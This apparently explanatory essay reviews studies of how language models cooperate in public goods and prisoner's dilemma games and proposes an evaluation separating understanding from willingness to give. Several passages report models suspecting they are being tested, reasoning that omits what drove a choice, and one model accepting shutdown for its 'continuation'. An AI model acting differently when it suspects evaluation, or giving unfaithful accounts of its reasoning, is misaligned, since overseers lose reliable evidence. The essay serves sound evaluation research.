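| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 528 | Models and programs |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 346 | Models and programs |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 378 | Models and programs |

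Only three of the ten games are public goods games. Each has four players with 10 tokens apiece, and *m* is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3. Affonso doesn't report contribution rates for these games separately. The analysis also counts each round as either cooperative or not, so it's unclear how a contribution of 4 tokens was classified.

Affonso wrongly describes the return of 0.8 as "above individual cost of contribution". A token kept is worth 1, and Affonso's own prediction that selfish players give nothing depends on this. The description of the pot is a bigger problem, because Affonso writes that the total is multiplied by *m* and then shared equally. If all four players gave 10 tokens with *m* at 0.8, each would get back 8, and everyone would be worse off than if nobody had given. Affonso also states that full contribution is best for the group, so the text probably misdescribes the usual formula.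 If the prompts used the formula as written, each contribution would reduce the group's total earnings.

Some other games have similar problems. In one, players harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take more than 70 units in total. Affonso puts the group's best harvest well below 70, but under the stated payoffs the group earns the most by taking exactly 70. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators together earn 6 points, while a cooperator and a defector together earn 7. A model that computed the group's total correctly could therefore look uncooperative.

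The differences between models are too large for such flaws to explain all of them, but the ranking may not carry over to other games. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 21st of the 25 models here, yet in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment it gave 94 percent of its tokens, the most of any model. A general disposition to cooperate should not vary that much between games. Affonso also finds that Llama cooperated more often after an opponent defected (22.2 percent) than after one cooperated (14.3 percent), which neither kindness nor self-interest explains well.

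GPT-4o Mini defects 49.7 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 93.7 percent, which is less than double. Affonso warns that a company replacing the first with the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but that factor comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

### Programmed opponents

Affonso's programs follow fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last choice. But the prompts describe the program as "another player", so someone still appears to benefit when the language model cooperates. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, by contrast, participants playing with computers knew that no other participant could benefit.

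The nine most expensive models in the sample faced only such programs, while the other 16 also played one another, which could account for some of the gap between the two groups. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72 percent of rounds and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 50 percent. Haiku cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 5.1 percent of the time after a defection. If Haiku had responded the same way to opponents as cooperative as Opus's, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 percentage points higher, closing almost half of the gap between the two models. The difference in opponents probably explains less than this, because Opus's opponents cooperated partly in response to Opus's own choices.

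The last round is more informative, because nobody can reward or punish a choice made there. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47 to 1.5 percent. Both models responded to the end of the game, so their earlier cooperation looks like an attempt to gain from later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that it treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that it may not have applied the reasoning that shows defection earns more at the end. Affonso did not give the models a comprehension check, which could help to decide between these explanations.

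### Defection as a textbook answer

Low cooperation doesn't prove understanding either. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, and in an explanation that Affonso presents as typical, it called defection "the dominant strategy" because the opponent had defected repeatedly. Whether a strategy is dominant doesn't depend on the opponent's record, so the model gave the standard answer with a reason that doesn't support it.

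Constant defection can also be a poor way to earn points. Suppose a model plays ten rounds against a program that cooperates first and then copies the model's last choice. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. A model that always defects earns 5 points once and 1 point nine times, for a total of 14. That is less than half of the 32 points it could earn by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. Even cooperating in every round would earn it 30. Defecting throughout is the right solution when both players are selfish and both know it, which is how textbooks usually set the problem.

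Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters, which removes one hint that this is a known game. But the basic version uses the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model may recognise. Recognition is even harder to detect in a public goods game, because the textbook answer is to contribute nothing, and a selfish player who understood the payoffs would do the same. A model that treats the prompt as an exercise may contribute nothing in the game but still share resources readily in a task that doesn't look like an exercise.

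### Changing a model's giving from the inside

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of giving in the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They started with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide 100 units of money with an anonymous recipient. The payoffs are hard to misread because the recipient gains whatever the giver loses. The model gave away 46.4 percent with a neutral prompt, 49.1 percent when the prompt called it "generous" and 22.1 percent when the prompt called it "selfish". These averages weight each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it, so they don't depend on how many times the model was run.

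The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components called features. They selected 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. Some of these features are usually active in tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Replacing their values under the generous prompt with those from the selfish prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with an equal number of features, chosen at random from the selected features that the researchers could not classify by type of task, reduced giving by only 0.6 points.

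Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences into a single adjustment. Adding it to the model's activity while the model answered neutral prompts raised contributions in a public goods game, and subtracting it lowered them. In a trust game, where an investor sends money that another player may return, the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the endowment when they added the adjustment and fell to 2.8 percent when they subtracted it. The answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment doesn't simply raise or lower every number the model gives.

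This is good evidence that the same internal features influence giving in several games, which a separate misreading of each game would not easily explain. But the features may represent following an instruction rather than concern for others, because the researchers found them by telling the model to be generous or selfish. The output words that the features promote include "zero" and "minimal" on one side and "split" and "equal" on the other, so the adjustment may also favour certain ways of dividing an amount without affecting how the model weighs anyone's earnings. The arithmetic puzzles can't rule this out, because they involve nothing to divide. A game with an *m* above 1 could test it, because a selfish player who understands that game gives everything. If the "selfish" adjustment still lowered contributions there, it would be promoting small gifts rather than self-interest.

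## Designing an AI evaluation that separates understanding from willingness to cooperate

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Huynh and colleagues, and Affonso measured how much language models give, but none reports testing whether the models understood what giving cost, or running a version of the game in which nobody else could benefit. The experiments with people suggest how to do both.

Several published works recommend parts of such a procedure for AI systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on deceptive AI with earlier attempts to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. It advises researchers to include control conditions, state what a mundane explanation would predict, and test what a system can do separately from what it tends to do. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (Cooperative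 AI Foundation) warns that agents may cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing goals, which would give false reassurance about their safety. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) recommends varying the payoffs, the co-player and how public the decision is, and stating the assumption behind each comparison. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides a test in which a consistent player's behaviour should not change.

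None of these works sets out the sequence described here, which follows the experiments with people.

### An existing test that separates helpfulness from skill

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built something close to it for a different task. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on jobs that each required four pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. Sending a piece cost the sender nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A group could still fail, either because its agents did not send what others requested or because they did not request the right pieces and submit finished jobs. To separate these causes, the researchers had software make all the requests in one version and answer all of them in another. The table gives the jobs completed as a percentage of what perfect play achieves:

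| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

On their own, the o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents both did badly, but for different reasons. The o3 agents did nearly all the possible work once software supplied the information, so they had been failing to share it. The Gemini agents shared well but were bad at requesting and submitting.

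The figures for o3-mini are harder to explain. Its agents answered 94.6 percent of requests when they wrote the requests themselves, yet they completed only a third as many jobs when software made the requests for them. This control should only have removed a source of failure, but the constant stream of automatic requests may also have changed how the agents behaved, much as playing with a computer may change how confused a participant is.

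Sending also took nothing away from the agents, so the experiment measures whether they follow an instruction to help, not whether they would give anything up to do so. Testing that requires a game where giving leaves the giver with less.

### Six kinds of session

The basic game can be the familiar one with four players, 20 units each and an *m* of 0.4, played for a single round so that the agent cannot influence anyone. Unlike a student, a language model retains nothing from earlier sessions unless a developer has added a memory, so an evaluator can test the same model on every version without one affecting the next.

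| Session | What it isolates | Advice published for AI systems | Inferred from experiments with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions only | Knowledge of the payoffs | Summerfield and colleagues: test ability and tendency separately | Ask about several totals, and about the group |
| 2. Play in which people benefit | Giving for all reasons together | Perrault and Wilder: vary the co-player | Pay real beneficiaries |
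| 3. Play in which nobody else benefits | Giving that needs no beneficiary | Summerfield and colleagues: include a control | Use scripts that earn nothing |
| 4. Play with a higher best contribution | Mistakes that reduce giving | Perrault and Wilder: vary the payoffs | Use an *m* above 1 and an interior optimum |
| 5. Play with new numbers and words | Responses to presentation | Han and colleagues: rescale every payoff | Reword the instructions |
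| 6. Play after an explanation | Mistakes that teaching removes | Yadav and colleagues: try explicit instructions | Explain both optima, and repeat the control |

The evaluator asks which contribution earns the agent the most when the others give 0, 30 or 60 units in total, and which contribution earns the group the most. The evaluator uses several totals because, as Strømland and colleagues point out, people can answer correctly for one and still miss the general rule. The evaluator should also ask about points and avoid the word "should", because wording can affect a model's answers. According to *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), o3's predictions of game outcomes came closer to the theoretical optimum when the prompt described the players as playing optimally instead of reasonably.

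**Games in which people benefit.** The evaluator tells the agent that three people will receive money for the units credited to them, and then pays them. The prompt should add that nobody will learn what the agent chose, because in Perrault and Wilder's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol put more weight on another model's earnings when it read that future partners would see its decisions.

Results are also easier to interpret when the beneficiaries are people rather than copies of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that another instance could receive 10,000 extra credits when the prompt called that instance its "continuation", but almost never when otherwise identical text called it a "fork". Perrault and Wilder interpret this as greater concern for an instance that seems closer, but an agent that treats its continuation as itself may just be acting selfishly.

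The prompt must also say who receives the agent's own earnings, and the recipient must be the same in every session. A company usually deploys an agent to earn or save money for a client, so an agent that keeps its units for a client may be loyal rather than selfish.

**Play in which nobody else benefits.** The co-players are now scripts, and the prompt states that their contributions are already fixed and that the evaluator will delete whatever they earn. Calling a script "another player", as Affonso did, would defeat the purpose. The scripts should repeat the contributions used in the version with people, as in Ferraro and Vossler's experiment with twins. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, people gave computers almost as much as they gave other people, which is the best reason to include this session.

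**A higher best contribution.** With an *m* of 1.6, giving all 20 units earns the most for both the agent and the group. The agent loses 0.6 on each misplaced unit, the same as when *m* is 0.4, so a selfish agent that makes random errors should miss the best contribution by about the same amount in both games. The 2013 black-box experiment used these two returns. The evaluator should use scripts as the other players in this game, so that rivalry with other people can't explain why an agent holds back.

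The interior game could be designed so that giving 7 units earns the agent the most and giving 12 earns the group the most. Giving less than 7 hurts everyone, and giving more than 12 lowers the group's total payoff, so an agent that understands the game and wants to help will give between 7 and 12. Recalde and colleagues' hurried participants often gave too little in a game of this type. *Coopshift* (2026) draws on human experiments that varied *m*, group size and the separate returns to the giver and the others, and argues for identifying exactly which payoff a study changes. That supports the general idea, but using an *m* above 1 is an inference from the human results.

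The evaluator rewords the game and multiplies every payoff by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Han and colleagues tested five models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using five languages and ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed considerably with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models.

One of their results looks very much like a misreading. When every penalty in the prompt was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. A model that mistook the penalties for rewards would behave this way, because the cooperative option would seem to give a selfish player more whatever the other player did, and mutual defection would seem to give the pair the highest total. The researchers did not test comprehension, so this is only a possible explanation, but it is a good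 reason to repeat the comprehension questions at every scale and in every language. Their Arabic and Chinese prompts, taken unchanged from an earlier project, listed penalties and then told the agent to maximise its reward.

Contributions can change with scale even when an agent isn't confused. An agent with a fixed taste for giving should give less as the points at stake grow, because giving then means forgoing more points.

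Rewording a prompt can change the difference between sessions as well as the level of giving. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game with 10 points each per round, and told each model that its partner was either "another AI agent" or itself. In one pairing, Claude Sonnet 4 was told to maximise its own payoff and GPT-4o to prioritise collective welfare. Sonnet gave 3.9 points more per round when told it was playing itself. The researchers then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules in every round and no longer asked for reasoning, and the difference fell to −0.3 points. An evaluator who had tried only the original wording would have reported a large effect of the partner's identity.

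**Play after an explanation.** The evaluator repeats the sessions with human and scripted co-players, but the prompt now states which contribution earns the agent the most and which earns the group the most. The Munich researchers tried such an explanation only with human co-players, so the scripted sessions would add the missing test. Yadav and colleagues found that explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that mainly lacked skill.

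An explanation is riskier with a language model than with a student, because a model trained to follow instructions may treat "you earn the most by giving nothing" as a request to give nothing. Testing a second version of the explanation, which adds that the agent is free to choose any amount, would show how much this misreading affects the result.

### An invented example

Suppose that an agent answers every question in session 1 correctly and then gives these average amounts. All the figures are invented.

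| Session | Best for the agent's own earnings | Units given |
|---|---|---|
| People benefit, *m* = 0.4 | 0 | 12 |
| Nobody else benefits, *m* = 0.4 | 0 | 8 |
| Nobody else benefits, *m* = 1.6 | 20 | 14 |
| People benefit, after the explanation | 0 | 7 |
| Nobody else benefits, after the explanation | 0 | 3 |

An evaluator who ran only the game with people would report that the agent gives away 12 units, or 60 percent of its endowment. But the agent gives 8 units even when nobody gains from them, so only the difference of 4 units is evidence of concern for others.

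Generosity can't explain the contribution of 14 units, because the agent lost 3.6 points by keeping 6 units that would have earned it 1.6 each in the pot, and keeping them neither helped nor harmed anyone else. The agent loses the same number of points per misplaced unit in both games, so errors that left it 6 units below the best contribution in one could plausibly push it about 6 units above the best contribution in the other. That would explain most of the 8 units it gave to scripts.

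The explanation offers a separate estimate. It lowered giving to scripts from 8 units to 3, so if it worked by correcting mistakes, misunderstanding accounts for 5 of the original 12 units. Concern accounts for 4. The remaining 3 could be habit, or mistakes that survived the explanation, or something else, and the evaluator should leave them unassigned, as Andreoni did with the giving he could not classify:

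| | Units | Share of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Given only when people benefit | 4 | 33% |
| Given to scripts until the explanation | 5 | 42% |
| Unassigned | 3 | 25% |
| **Range for concern** | 4 to 7 | 33% to 58% |
| **Range for misunderstanding** | 5 to 8 | 42% to 67% |

These ranges assume that the agent misunderstands the game equally whether or not people benefit, and that the effects of its motives are additive. Both assumptions should be reported beside the ranges. The sessions after the explanation provide a partial check. In this example, the agent gives 4 more units to people than to scripts both before and after the explanation. If it had instead given 9 units to people and 3 to scripts afterward, the difference would have grown to 6. Confusion would then have been hiding some of its concern, and the original estimate of 4 would have been too low.

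Sampling error widens the ranges further. With 100 sessions for each score and a standard deviation of 6 units, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 4 runs from about 2.3 to 5.7. But 100 sessions with one prompt only measure the response to that prompt. Suppose that five wordings of the instructions produce differences of 9, 6, 4, 1 and 0. The average is still 4, but if we treat the five as a sample of the wordings an evaluator might have chosen, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 8.6. Because this interval includes zero, the evaluator could no longer say with confidence that the agent cares who benefits.

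A higher score for concern is not necessarily better. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism because others can exploit an agent that always gives. To test whether an AI can be exploited this way, the evaluator would have to add a repeated game in which the other players give nothing.

### Knowing the answer and using it

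The agent in the example answered every question correctly but still kept 6 units when giving them paid best. Real models show similar gaps between understanding and action. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a test in which the language model Gemma 2 27B had to choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. It worked out the relevant quantities correctly in 89 percent of its written explanations but did not reliably choose the option they favoured.

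Models may also fail to use information that they never put into words. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) decoded three models' predictions of an opponent's moves from their internal activity. In about 95 percent of games, the best reply to those predictions would have earned more than the model's actual play.

A perfect quiz score is therefore weak evidence that an agent knew what giving cost when it gave. Asking the questions just before the decision would test that knowledge closer to the choice, but might also prompt the selfish answer, as the ape trainers prompted signs. The evaluator can measure this effect by running both versions. If the agent gives 12 units without the questions and 5 with them, the questions affect giving, perhaps by reminding the agent of the payoffs or by hinting that the evaluator is interested in maximising earnings. The game with an *m* of 1.6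 helps to distinguish these explanations, because there the same questions should raise giving towards 20.

Answer format can also distort the scores. When Han and colleagues' software could not interpret a reply, it prompted the model again, and after three failures it recorded defection. They allowed this for at most 2 percent of decisions. The equivalent in a public goods game would be to record a contribution of zero, which would make an agent that gives unreadable replies look selfish. The evaluator should therefore count those replies separately. *Not a Monolith* (2026) raises a related problem: when models write out a whole strategy and a tool from the same provider turns it into a program, the results reflect both a model's disposition and its ability to code.

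### Habit, disbelief and suspicion

An agent may give to scripts because its training has made it helpful in almost any situation that looks like teamwork, rather than because it misunderstands the game. The interior game can help distinguish this habit from simply splitting the endowment, since an agent that gives from habit may give more than 12 units and make the group poorer, while one that splits its endowment will give about 10 in every game. As with people, a habit of giving makes gifts poor evidence of concern, but it may still be worth knowing about because the agent's colleagues will benefit if it persists in real work.

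Some agents may not believe that the beneficiaries exist, even if the evaluator pays real people. These agents would treat people and scripts alike, so the difference between the sessions would understate their concern for others. The evaluator can ask agents whether they think anyone will receive the money, but only after the decision, so that the question cannot affect their choice.

If an agent recognises the test, the difference between its contributions with people and with scripts may instead overstate its concern. It may be generous to people and sensible with scripts because it thinks the evaluator wants to see that. Separate sessions help, because no single prompt then shows the contrast, but repeating the rules does not help. In Long and Teplica's original version, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the repetition, and once counted a "SEVENTH reminder" with "increasing emphasis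 on the competitive framing". Such remarks were rare, and the word "reminder" appeared in only 41 of 18,000 rounds.

An agent may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Perrault and Wilder counted how often responses referred to a test or simulation. When the prompt openly called the situation an evaluation, 46 percent of responses from GLM 5.3 and 29 percent from Claude Fable 5.1 did so. Across all versions of the prompt, only 4 of 400 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol did. Perrault and Wilder regard such rates as a minimum for how often models suspect a test. They also found that written reasoning often omitted the fact that had changed a model's choice, so an evaluator can't rely on that reasoning to tell kind gifts from confused ones.

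The points may not matter to the agent. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that it is unclear what models' preferences are, although the three they tested consistently chose more credits over fewer when nothing else differed. The evaluator should first check this by offering the agent a simple choice between 10 points and 20. An agent that picks at random gives up nothing by contributing, so its contribution of 12 units can't show what it would sacrifice for others.

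The Cooperative AI Foundation objects more broadly to all tests of this kind because behaviour in a toy game may not carry over to complicated work, even when the game has no textbook answer. It recommends measuring one property at a time across many different tasks, which are also easier to disguise. To disguise the public goods game, an evaluator could give four agents 20 hours of computing time each, to spend on their own assignments or on repairing a tool they all use. The evaluator would keep the payoffs and the control, in which the other three agents' assignments are dummies that nobody needs, and check whether the difference of 4 units remains.
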